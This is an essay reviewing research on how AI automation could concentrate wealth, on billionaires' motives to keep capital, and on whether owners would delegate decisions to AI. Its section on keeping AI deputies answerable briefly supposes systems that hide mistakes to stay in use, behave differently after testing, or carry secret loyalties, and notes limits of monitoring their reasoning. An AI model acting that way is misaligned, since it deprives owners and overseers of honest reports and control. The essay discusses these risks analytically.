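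They expect it to go higher than 0.75, because people own different kinds of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help run a robot factory. Shares in companies are more useful, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies have also been private, so small investors couldn't buy into them directly. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

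Inequality could still level off, at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses. But people save different shares of their income. If nearly all income comes from capital, those who save more pull steadily ahead, and others can't catch up through rising wages.

If a group starts with 1% of all wealth and saves 90% of its income while everyone else saves 80%, its share grows faster when capital earns more. At a 10% annual return, the group's wealth grows by 9% a year and everyone else's by 8%, so the group owns half of all wealth after about 500 years. At a 30% return, which is closer to what some people expect from full automation, it takes about 190 years.

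Trammell and Patel say the result holds as long as some people persistently save more than others, "for whatever reason", and they don't try to explain why some do. A miser, a founder who keeps shares for their votes and an heir who ignores the money would all grow richer relative to people who spend. Selection would then work on fortunes themselves, much as it works on the membership of rich lists, and would favor whatever makes people keep their wealth.

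It would also favor people who take large risks without risking ruin. Trammell and Patel point to the Kelly rule, an investment formula that makes the logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible on average. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time, which makes wealth grow by about 2% per bet in the long run. Somebody who staked everything each time would have a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. People who gamble everything may dominate a rich list for a generation, but they should lose out over centuries.

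New entrepreneurs and wasteful heirs would also break up fewer old fortunes. Newcomers could no longer overtake rich families if the best entrepreneurs were AI systems that those families owned. Heirs could still squander an inheritance, but they could never earn it back, so their parents would have more reason to lock it in a trust. Foundations would grow too, by about 25% a year if they earned 30% and paid out the 5% that US law requires.

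### How much of this has to come true

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. That would require either that machines replace workers perfectly, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage, or that capital grow forever. Capital can grow forever only if each additional machine always earns more than the value it loses each year plus the return savers demand for waiting to spend their money.

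Fast progress makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value in a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% of its price each year to be worth buying, however many machines already exist. If returns drop below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 60% or 70%.

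Albrecht's objection is a good argument against predictions about the distant future, but it does less to weaken today's incentive to keep capital. A founder deciding whether to keep a stake for another 20 years could benefit even if capital's share of income never reached 100%. A rise from 35% to 65% would nearly double what owners as a group receive from an economy of the same size. Obsolescence is the more practical worry. A warehouse of chips would soon be worth very little if its owner didn't replace them, but a shareholder can leave that to the company's managers.

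*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that automation can raise wages while reducing labor's share of income and increasing capital's, if labor's share starts above a certain level. In the middle row of the table, for example, wages rise by 14% while labor's share falls from 67% to 59%. If that happened, people would have less reason to save out of fear of being left with nothing, though owners of capital would still gain more than workers.

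Others doubt that ownership would still matter by then. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but says they also assume, without stating it, that people survive, keep control of the machines and remain the main owners of capital, and that everyone goes on respecting property claims of unlimited size. He finds this combination implausible. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and eventually own nearly everything, and that if they couldn't, they would have trouble doing business at all.

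Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares relying on legal title against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Large fortunes might not be secure even if AI turns out to be safe. Trammell and Patel themselves want a steep worldwide tax on capital. They think that, if democracy lasts, redistribution should be easier once people no longer need high pay to motivate them to work.

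These doubts should affect people differently depending on their wealth. Someone with $200,000 who sees only a 10% chance that savings will survive AGI has a strong reason to spend the money now. A billionaire can't spend most of the fortune, so even a 10% chance that it will one day buy a lot may be enough reason to keep it. But a low chance that the fortune will survive also makes giving it away more attractive.

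### A race to own the machines

Trammell and Patel mostly describe what happens after full automation. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how people would behave beforehand if they expected their wealth when AI arrives to determine how much AI they control.

In his model, all households start out equally rich. Each year there is some chance that transformative AI appears, and everyone agrees on the odds. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%, and AI takes over every job. The total amount of labor stays the same, but its wages now go to whoever controls the AI workers. A household with wealth k, when the average is K, gets AI labor in proportion to

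(k/K)<sup>λ</sup>,

where λ (lambda) sets how strongly wealth counts. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had handed each one an AI worker to replace its own wages. At λ = 1, a household 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labor. At λ = 4, it gets 46% more, because 1.1<sup>4</sup> is about 1.46. Maresca doesn't specify whether markets or politics would produce this allocation.

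Households save until giving up one more unit of consumption costs them as much as it gains them:

u′(c) = β × E[(1 + r) × u′(c′)] + p × (λ/k) × V.

The left side is the marginal utility of consumption today. The first term on the right is the usual reward for saving, the return r on capital, valued at next year's expected marginal utility and discounted by β. The second term is the product of p, the chance that AI arrives next year; λ/k, the proportional increase in the household's AI labor from one more unit of wealth; and V, the value today of all the wages that AI labor will ever earn. If λ is zero, the second term disappears and people save as they would in an ordinary model.

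Lending money doesn't help a household in this contest, because only capital counts toward its share. Lenders therefore demand extra interest for giving up the chance at a larger share, which pushes the interest rate above the return on machines. Maresca calculated the starting rates using forecasts from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more weight on advanced AI arriving early.

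| λ | AI labor for a household 10% richer than average | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No extra | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 10% more | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 21% more | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 46% more | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

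Most of the increase in the one-year rate comes from having any contest. Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds between 7 and 13 percentage points, and raising it further to 4 adds only one or two more.

Saving more to compete for AI labor doesn't help if every household does it. If they all become 10% richer, the average rises by 10% too, k/K is still 1, and each household gets the same AI labor as before. They have consumed less in the meantime, and would have been better off if they had all agreed to save less. But a household that saved less on its own would get less AI labor, so none does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

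Households in the model initially save about 80% of the economy's output. Without the contest, they would at first consume more than the economy produces, because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca admits the 80% figure is extreme and thinks real-world frictions would lower it.

A more basic objection is that Maresca treats AI as a gain in productivity plus a fixed supply of AI workers to divide up, when people can build more. Extra saving would pay for data centers and chips, which would add AI workers and might bring transformative AI sooner, so the saving wouldn't simply cancel out. Maresca acknowledges that AI labor could be modeled as something people accumulate, but leaves that for later work. Spending on AI already looks more like adding to the supply than dividing up a fixed one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey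 that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025.

Despite this objection, people still have a reason to race to the extent that they compete for things that saving can't multiply, such as a controlling stake in the leading AI company. Even if everyone owned more machines, only one group could hold most of that company's votes.

### What the race would mean for billionaires

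The households in Maresca's model are identical, so his results don't show how the very rich would behave. But his formula implies that the contest could be fiercest among them, because a high λ turns a lead in wealth into a much larger lead in AI labor. The ratio between two people's AI labor equals the ratio of their wealth, raised to the power λ. Musk's $890 billion is about 5.9 times Ellison's $150 billion, so Musk would get about 5.9 times as much AI labor at λ = 1, about 35 times as much at λ = 2, and more than 1,200 times as much at λ = 4.

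Billionaires can't save much more, as Maresca's households do, because they already save nearly everything. Halving a yearly budget of $100 million would add almost nothing to a $150 billion fortune. They could instead postpone gifts, move money into AI companies, borrow against their shares to buy more, or stay at work if they thought their company would grow faster with them in charge. More AI labor would be useful to them whether they wanted to cure diseases, settle Mars or stay in command.

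Less wealthy investors may be buying AI shares as insurance against AI that takes away their livelihoods. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI wrote except for the preface, describes a model of this behavior. In the model, these investors can't buy a stake in private AI companies, so they bid up the price of the public ones. If Chen's account is right, high prices for AI shares don't show that buyers expect to get ahead. They may only be trying not to fall too far behind, and their purchases make the people who already own AI companies richer.

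### Interest rates so far

Economists had looked for signs of AGI in interest rates before Maresca added the race. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that anyone who expected AGI soon would want to save less, whether they expected it to make them rich or to kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer more interest, so rates after inflation would be high. But the 30- to 50-year rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that AGI was probably a long way off or that the markets were badly wrong. Low rates should be even more surprising under Maresca's model, because the race pushes rates up further.

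Rates also seem to have moved in the wrong direction when AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields on long-term government and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, that would mean investors had come to expect less growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. The fall in yields doesn't look like the start of a race for ownership. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Basil Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

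However, low rates may not rule out a race. Maresca has since built a different model, in which AGI can lower interest rates, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return for holding shares rather than safe loans rises from 6% to more than 20%. If AGI would affect markets this way, people who looked only at bonds would miss it, and shareholders would have an even stronger reason not to sell.

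Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI moves income toward capital owners, who save a lot of it, and that their saving lowers the interest rate over time. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* adds that longer lives also lower rates, because people save more for old age, while AI raises rates. Because so many forces affect interest rates, their level can't show whether anyone is racing. Still, actual rates are evidence against Maresca's prediction of 10% to 16%, unless hardly anyone with money to invest shares the beliefs he assumed for the households in his model.

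In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In Maresca's first model, an earlier arrival raises p in the near term and intensifies the race, so investors who believed both the forecast and the model would immediately demand very high interest.

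How owners use their money would be more direct evidence. Public complaints about the Giving Pledge have been about who controls the gifts, not about keeping capital for AGI. Anthropic's founders have more reason than most to take AGI seriously, and they still made their 80% pledge. But founders who expected their shares to buy far more in a few years might make the same pledge and delay giving.

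## Whether abundance would make further wealth pointless

Elon Musk, who owns more capital than anyone else, expects AI to make money useless within about ten years. If he is right, founders who keep their fortunes until AGI arrives will then have nothing to spend them on.

### The case that money will stop mattering

In November 2025 Musk told the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum that money would eventually "stop being relevant", and that robots and AI would make work optional within 10 to 20 years, as Salon (2025) reported. He has also called money "a database for labor allocation", according to Fortune (2025). He meant that wages direct people's work, so money loses its purpose once machines do all the work. By July 2026 he had given a date, saying "Money won't matter in 2036" in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026).

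He argues that people want money for things like food, housing, transport and entertainment, and that machines will supply more of these than anyone could consume. Some prices have already collapsed this way. According to Free Press Journal, Indians working in the Gulf used to spend precious earnings on short calls home, but internet calls now cost almost nothing.

Abundance could make further wealth pointless even if prices never reached zero. If a comfortable life cost $1,000 a year and everyone had far more than that, money would be like air, which people need but don't hoard. Fortunes might also shrink, because a share is a claim on future profits, and a company can't make much profit on goods that its competitors sell for almost nothing.

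The investor Vinod Khosla accepted the forecast on one condition, writing that money won't matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, notes that Musk and Khosla both have large financial stakes in AI, which gives them a reason to talk up what it will do.

Musk isn't acting as if money will be useless in ten years. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk said money doesn't matter*, points out that days after the interview he launched X Money, a payment service with a deposit account and a debit card. The launch is consistent with his forecast, since he told The Economist that people would need money until then, but keeping $890 billion is harder to reconcile with it. If money will be useless in ten years, the sensible thing is to spend it or give it to somebody who can use it before then. To get rid of his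 fortune in that time, Musk would have to spend or give away about $244 million a day, even if it earned nothing.

Musk told The Economist that the only thing his wealth gives him is "control of the direction of the companies", and that even this won't matter once AI is in charge. In June, Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, asked him whether money was losing its value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire. Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*).

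So even if his forecast comes true, abundance would only remove a use of money that no longer matters to him. It would give everyone else more food, housing and entertainment than they could consume, but billionaires already have that, and many keep accumulating wealth anyway.

### Wants that run out and wants that don't

Whether extra wealth becomes pointless depends on whether its owner's preferences are satiable, so that a limited amount nearly fulfils them, or insatiable.

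The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a test for the most extreme kind of insatiable preference. Someone who always values twice the resources twice as much would stake everything they have on a 50–50 chance of slightly more than doubling it. The essay *No easy eutopia* uses a similar gamble to compare futures. An excellent future is more than twice as good as a mediocre one if a 50–50 gamble between the excellent future and near-term extinction is better than the mediocre future for certain.

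Suppose three people have $1 billion each. The first person's satisfaction is proportional to wealth w (linear utility). The second's rises by the same amount each time wealth doubles (logarithmic utility). The third's is w/(w + $10 million), which is 0.5 at $10 million and approaches but never reaches 1 (bounded utility). The table shows how much satisfaction each would gain by going from $1 billion to $2 billion, and how large a prize each would need to accept a 50-50 bet that would leave them with $1 million if they lost.

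| Utility | Gain from the second billion, relative to the gain from $1 million to $1 billion | Prize needed to take the bet | Gain from the second billion if everything becomes 100 times cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 100% | $2 billion | 100 times as large |
| Logarithmic | 10% | $1 trillion | Unchanged |
| Bounded | 0.5% | No prize is large enough | One hundredth as large |

If everything becomes 100 times cheaper, $1 billion buys what $100 billion buys today. An owner with logarithmic utility is better off, but because log(100w) = log(100) + log(w), going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds as much utility as it did before. Abundance makes every extra dollar more valuable to someone with linear utility, and it makes further wealth pointless only for someone with bounded utility.

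This arithmetic can't show which row describes real billionaires. The happiness data fit the logarithmic row at ordinary incomes and look closer to the bounded row among millionaires, but they measure how people feel, not everything they want. Turning down Bostrom's bet doesn't prove much either, because a person with logarithmic utility would turn it down and still want a second billion.

### What would still cost money

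Keynes expected rising incomes to bring a three-hour working day by 2030. In *How Much is Enough?* (2009), his biographer Skidelsky assumed that Western countries were about two thirds of the way to the income Keynes had in mind. Working hours should then have fallen by about two thirds, but they had fallen by only a third and had stopped falling in the 1980s. Many people work long hours because they have rent to pay, so this isn't a clean test of whether wants are insatiable, but it does suggest that people's idea of enough rises with their incomes.

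Some things would also stay scarce however many robots there were. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects people to keep paying for goods and services that they value partly because a human was involved, which he calls the relational sector. For example, patients might pay extra for a doctor to explain a diagnosis, even if machines did the rest of the doctor's job.

Imas has some experimental evidence for this. He and his colleagues asked people how much real money they would pay for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that an AI had. When only one copy existed, people would pay much more for the human-made print. Raising the number of copies to 500 greatly reduced what they would pay for the human-made print but didn't change what they would pay for the AI-made one. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist.

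Today a billionaire can buy a lot of human attention with a small part of a fortune. A thousand staff at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, the annual return on $4 billion at 5%. But if everyone had all they needed, few people would want to work as servants for that salary. The price of an hour of someone's time might then depend on how much richer the buyer was than the seller, and human service would become a positional good, something people value for its rank or exclusivity and that not everyone can have.

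The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that he expects real estate on Earth and authentic old artifacts to remain prestige goods. If a hundred beachfront plots are for sale and all the bidders become 100 times richer, prices should rise about 100-fold and the same people will get the plots.

But positional goods cost only a small share of the largest fortunes today. Bezos has added a $69.5 million beach house to his $237 million compound in Miami, according to a headline that Fortune ran beside Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Together, they amount to about 0.1% of his fortune, which Gioino put at roughly $253 billion in July. Rich people might bid far more for land if everything else were nearly free, though this prediction rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

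Philip Trammell, one of the economists who predicted extreme inequality after full automation, doubts that human-made goods will take most of people's spending. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that machines would soon give people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, and that people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending.

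Computing offers some evidence for both sides. The number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on them has fallen, which suggests that people may have been running out of uses for them. But an H100, a chip for running AI models, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out, because smarter models had made computing power more useful. Imas says economists lack the data on consumer demand they would need to predict whether abundance will leave people wanting more.

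A longer life may be the new product that billionaires want most. Readsome's *Deep Utopia*, a summary of Bostrom's book of that name, lists life extension among the needs that could stay expensive after machines have met the basic ones. But living longer does not in itself require a much larger fortune. At a 5% return, someone who spends $50 million a year needs about $858 million to do so for 40 years and $1 billion to do so forever. Only very expensive treatments would make the required fortune much larger. Longer lives might do more to prolong power. Buffett and Charles V gave up their positions when they were old or ill, whereas a founder who didn't age could stay.

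Alexander divides the galaxy's 400 billion stars among the world's 3,000 billionaires, which gives each more than 130 million. Someone whose wants can be satisfied would have no reason to fight over the last few million. But Musk told The Economist that he wants to "propagate consciousness into the future to the maximum degree possible", and no number of stars is enough for that. He has also predicted that SpaceX will be worth more than the rest of Earth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk*. That prediction is odd for a future without money, unless he means that the company will control more resources.

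### Security, rank, control and philanthropy

Cheap goods make people secure only if they can count on getting them. Someone who has lost their wages to machines and doesn't trust the government to replace that income has a good reason to save, even when food costs almost nothing. A reliable guaranteed income should weaken that motive. It would probably change little for billionaires, though. In De Nardi and colleagues' model of retirement, medical costs explained most of the saving by poorer households but, on their own, hardly any by richer ones. The threats to billionaires' security are confiscation and war, and another billion dollars would do little to protect them from either.

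Abundance can't satisfy a desire for rank, because making everything 100 times cheaper doesn't change how a person's wealth compares with that of their rivals. Alexander suggests that people might move into virtual worlds, where anybody could be the richest person around. That would satisfy only people who want to feel that they rank first, whether or not they really do.

Abundance may make control more attractive, because owners would have far more machines to direct. In *The billionaire who did away with money* (2026), the left-wing economists Bellofiore and Vertova reply to Musk that money matters for more than buying goods: "It matters because it commands." They compare him to a king who says the crown gives him almost nothing, just the ability to reign. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk wants control so that SpaceX will pursue a colony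 on Mars even if that depresses short-term profits. Plentiful goods on Earth wouldn't remove that reason. The experiments on decision rights also found that many people will pay to decide even when they gain almost nothing from it, though the stakes were small.

Whether abundance would make further wealth pointless for philanthropists depends on their goals. A donor who wants every child to have vaccines and enough food has a goal that can be fully met, and abundance might meet it without their help, so they should give now, while the money can still make a difference. But a donor who wants there to be as many happy people as possible could always use more resources, since twice the resources could support roughly twice as many people. This second donor would pass Bostrom's test and could justify accumulating without limit on entirely unselfish grounds, though other people would find it hard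 to tell them apart from someone who just wanted more.

### Whether the game keeps its appeal

Some founders keep working because they are good at it and enjoy the contest. AGI threatens this motive more directly than cheap goods do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) uses the term "post-instrumentality" for a world in which nothing depends on human effort. He asks what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure it chases.

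Musk compares future work to growing vegetables. He told The Economist that the store's tomatoes will be better, but friends will still appreciate the ones from your garden. He expects AI to outperform people at everything as easily as the program Stockfish beats the best human chess players. His interviewer pointed out that people still play chess with each other.

Chess is evidence that people will keep playing a game after machines become better at it, but chess tournaments forbid players to use a computer, and business has no such rule. An investor who refused to use AI would lose money to those who used it, and one who did use it couldn't take much credit for the result. A founder who wanted a fair contest would need rivals to agree not to use AI, and with billions of dollars at stake they probably wouldn't agree.

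Relative wealth might also stop changing. Alexander describes a scenario in which everybody has equally good AI advisers and so earns the same return. If one person starts with $10 billion and another with $9 billion, the ratio between their fortunes will stay the same unless one of them spends or gives away a larger share. A person who uses money to keep score might get bored and look for a contest that still depends on people, such as politics.

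Billionaires might instead hold on to their wealth to protect their rank. In a frozen ranking, a donor who drops from 10th to 40th can never earn their way back up, so a gift would do more lasting damage to their rank than it does now. People can also enjoy winning without doing the work themselves, as racehorse owners do when their horses win. Nobody has tested which reaction would be more common among billionaires, and it probably depends on whether they prefer competing or being ahead.

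### How cheap sharing would be

If most people's wants have a limit, a small part of a vast economy could give them nearly everything they want. Alexander writes that a tiny amount of redistribution might "let even the poor live like kings".

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. If it grew by 30% a year, the rate in Maresca's model, it would be 1,000 times larger after about 26 years. Paying $100,000 a year to each of today's 8.3 billion people would then take less than 1% of output. For an owner with logarithmic utility, giving up 1% of their wealth would undo about a seventieth of the gain from doubling it. Going by the happiness data, that is less than 0.02 of a point on a 100-point scale. Even an owner with linear utility would lose only 1% of what they cared about, and one who cared only about rank would lose nothing if all the owners paid at the same rate.

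Different preferences also make it easier to reach a deal. People who want a good life on Earth could take a small, certain share and leave the other galaxies to those who want as much as possible. Deals are harder between people who want the same thing and can't share it, such as two founders who both want the final say.

All of this shows that sharing would cost owners little, but it doesn't show that they would share. Bellofiore and Vertova accuse Musk of confusing the ability to produce things with the right to get them. They point out that people already know how to grow enough food for everyone, yet some still starve.

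Some billionaires already resist sharing wealth they could easily afford to give up. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has spent $102 million fighting a proposed California tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion, according to a headline that Fortune ran beside Burleigh's October article. Gioino put Brin's fortune at about $271 billion in July, so the tax would take about 5% of it, which wouldn't noticeably affect his consumption. He may object to the principle, to losing shares that carry votes, or to how the state would spend the money. An owner could raise the same objections to a 1% tax after AGI, however easily they could afford it.

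Ioana Marinescu, an economist who studies basic income, told Fortune she worries that the people who benefit from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Musk told The Economist that he expects to pay "many trillions in tax" and is fine with that, but added that taxation will become somewhat irrelevant, along with money.

Owners might not get to choose. Alexander thinks it pretty likely that governments will stay in control and tax large fortunes heavily. He argues that voters may tolerate billionaires while the economy seems to need them, but be less generous to immortal ones who no longer work. He also describes an argument for the opposite outcome, that governments look after their citizens partly because a strong economy needs educated, productive people, and that AI labor would weaken this reason. Both arguments concern political conditions that nobody has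 yet seen.

If that second argument is right, people would be safer owning part of the economy than relying on payments that a government or donor could stop. Rogelberg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once backed a basic income, told The Atlantic in April 2026 that he now prefers "collective ownership". Shares would give people a legal claim on what the machines produce, but a small shareholder in a company like SpaceX would have almost no say in how the company used its machines.

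## Whether powerful people would choose to let AI decide

A founder with most of a company's votes could decide personally how the company uses its machines or let an AI system decide. The founder could delegate the decision, for example by letting the system set the prices in every store, and still be able to overrule or replace the system. A hand-over would mean permanently giving up the final say, for example by putting shares that carry ten votes each into a trust that must always vote as the system directs.

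### What keeps a deputy answerable

Powerful people already leave nearly all their decisions to others. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that it takes 1.5 million people to run Amazon. If each of them made ten decisions a day, and the chief executive made one every five minutes for ten hours, the chief executive would make about one in 125,000 of the company's decisions.

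Owners can accept this because they have some power over the people who decide for them. They can dismiss a bad manager, a court can punish a dishonest one, and ambitious colleagues have a reason to report both.

An owner can switch off or replace an AI system without paying severance. But fear of dismissal, which keeps human managers honest, may not work on a machine with no salary or reputation to lose. If a system did care about staying in use, it might hide its mistakes. Owners can test a system in thousands of invented situations before trusting it, far more than a human manager would accept, though good behavior in a test doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards.

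A court can't imprison software, so any legal penalty for what an AI system does falls on those who built or used it. That gives developers a reason to be careful, but it also means that an owner who delegates decisions to an AI may have nobody else to blame.

Rivalry could work if an owner has one system check another. The two would need to come from different developers, since copies of the same system will probably share faults.

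All of these checks depend on someone noticing when a system goes wrong. Researchers can often follow a model's reasoning because the model writes it out as text. But InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that more powerful systems can increasingly do complex work without writing out their steps. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

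An owner can also keep the power to overrule an AI system and still lose most of the control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Suppose an AI system looks at 400 companies and recommends three, and the chief executive picks one to buy. The chief executive made the final choice, but the system ruled out 397 companies that the chief executive may never have heard of.

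### What each motive predicts

An owner who only wants results should delegate to an AI system whenever the benefit of its better information outweighs the harm from any difference in aims. Suppose the best budget for a project is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100 million, and the harm from a wrong budget grows with the square of the error. An owner with no other information should choose $50 million. With amounts in millions of dollars, the average squared error is then 100²/12, or about 833. An AI system that can identify the best budget but always overspends by b has a squared error of b². The owner should therefore delegate if b is less than √833, or about $29 million. The owner can accept a larger difference in aims when the system has more information that the owner lacks.

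The same person has much less reason to give up the power to veto the AI's decisions. Suppose an owner's mistaken vetoes cost a $100 billion company 0.5% of its value each year. The veto is still worth having if there is more than a 0.5% chance each year that it will save the company from ruin. If the AI becomes so reliable that the chance falls below 0.5%, the owner can keep the veto and stop using it. The owner would gain nothing by giving it up, unless a partner or lender insists on a guarantee that the owner won't interfere.

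People who value deciding for its own sake would probably keep the choices that feel like theirs and delegate the rest. A founder who loves designing rockets might let AI run the payroll, negotiate with suppliers and choose the site of the next factory, but insist on designing the engine even after the AI has become better at it. More evidence of the AI's skill wouldn't change the founder's mind, because the refusal comes from love of the work, not doubt about the AI.

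Ordinary people seem to draw a similar line. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about how much of various everyday tasks they would want AI to do. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional matters. Those who worried that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted AI to do less of it, even after adjustment for trust in the system and expected savings. Worries about privacy made no clear difference after the same adjustments.

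When the researchers asked people who wanted some automation how AI should do the task, 48% of the usable answers described the AI doing it itself and 66% described it helping or working alongside them, with some answers counted as both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, overrule or make the final decision. But the researchers didn't ask who should have the last word, and many people may have assumed they would.

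Leaders who fear rivals may prefer AI to able subordinates. A successful general can lead a coup, and a popular deputy can win over the board, so these leaders have a reason to choose loyal but less capable people. An AI system without ambitions of its own would give them competent help without creating a rival.

But somebody has to build and maintain the system. Hadshar describes "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve its owner while secretly serving someone else, and thinks they might be very hard for outsiders to detect. A ruler who no longer feared his generals might therefore fear his engineers instead. We expect he would want a system trained by people he controls, or several systems from competing suppliers, and would always keep the final say.

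Someone who wants lasting influence might want an AI to carry out their wishes after death. Founders can already leave instructions in wills, trusts and foundations, but the people who carry them out may see things differently once the founder is gone. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a 2025 study of AI as a stand-in for patients, notes that human proxies under stress or in conflict often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes. An AI trained on a founder's letters and past decisions might follow the founder's wishes more closely, and could apply them to questions the founder never considered.

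This arrangement is delegation while the founder is alive. When the founder dies, it becomes a hand-over unless someone else has the power to correct the system. The wish for lasting influence may therefore be the motive most likely to lead to a deliberate hand-over, because founders lose the final say when they die anyway. Founders might still prefer people they trust, as Buffett did when he left his fortune for his children to distribute. Courts and legislatures could also set the arrangement aside, as they sometimes do with old trusts.

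### Experiments on delegating to machines

Simple statistical formulas have beaten human judgment at many kinds of prediction for decades, but professionals have often ignored them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used formulas to make clinical predictions.

In an earlier experiment, the same three researchers had found that most people were willing to rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

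They then tested whether giving people some control would reduce it. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a math test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory study | Chose the model, online study |
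| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People who were allowed to change the model's forecasts by two percentiles changed them by only 1.33 on average, and even a change of two hardly matters when the model typically misses by 17.5. They seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much. They also made better predictions than the people who couldn't change anything, because more of them used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same preference when the forecasts came from another person, so distrust of machines doesn't fully explain it.

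This task offered only small bonuses, and a founder deciding whether to sell a division has far more at stake. But if powerful people react the same way, a small right to make adjustments could lead them to accept a system that decides almost everything, while they still feel in charge.

More recent research suggests that people's wish to stay involved can make results worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over colored chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested offers, one with a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and one with a delegate that acted for them. They could ignore the AI on any turn and play for themselves, so they never fully gave up control, even with the delegate.

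The adviser was the favorite of 44% of participants, while only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. The same AI model powered all three versions, and its offers created more joint gain than people's own offers. But people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its recommendations.

A founder who cares only about results should learn from this to interfere less. But the case is weaker for someone who cares only about their own results, because the evidence that individuals gained by delegating was only suggestive. Some of the benefit went to other players, as people who weren't using the AI gained 21.6% more when others in their group used it.

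Delegating to AI can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying could earn them more. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they had to give a machine exact rules for what to report, and to about 50% when they chose examples for it to learn from. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose complete accuracy.

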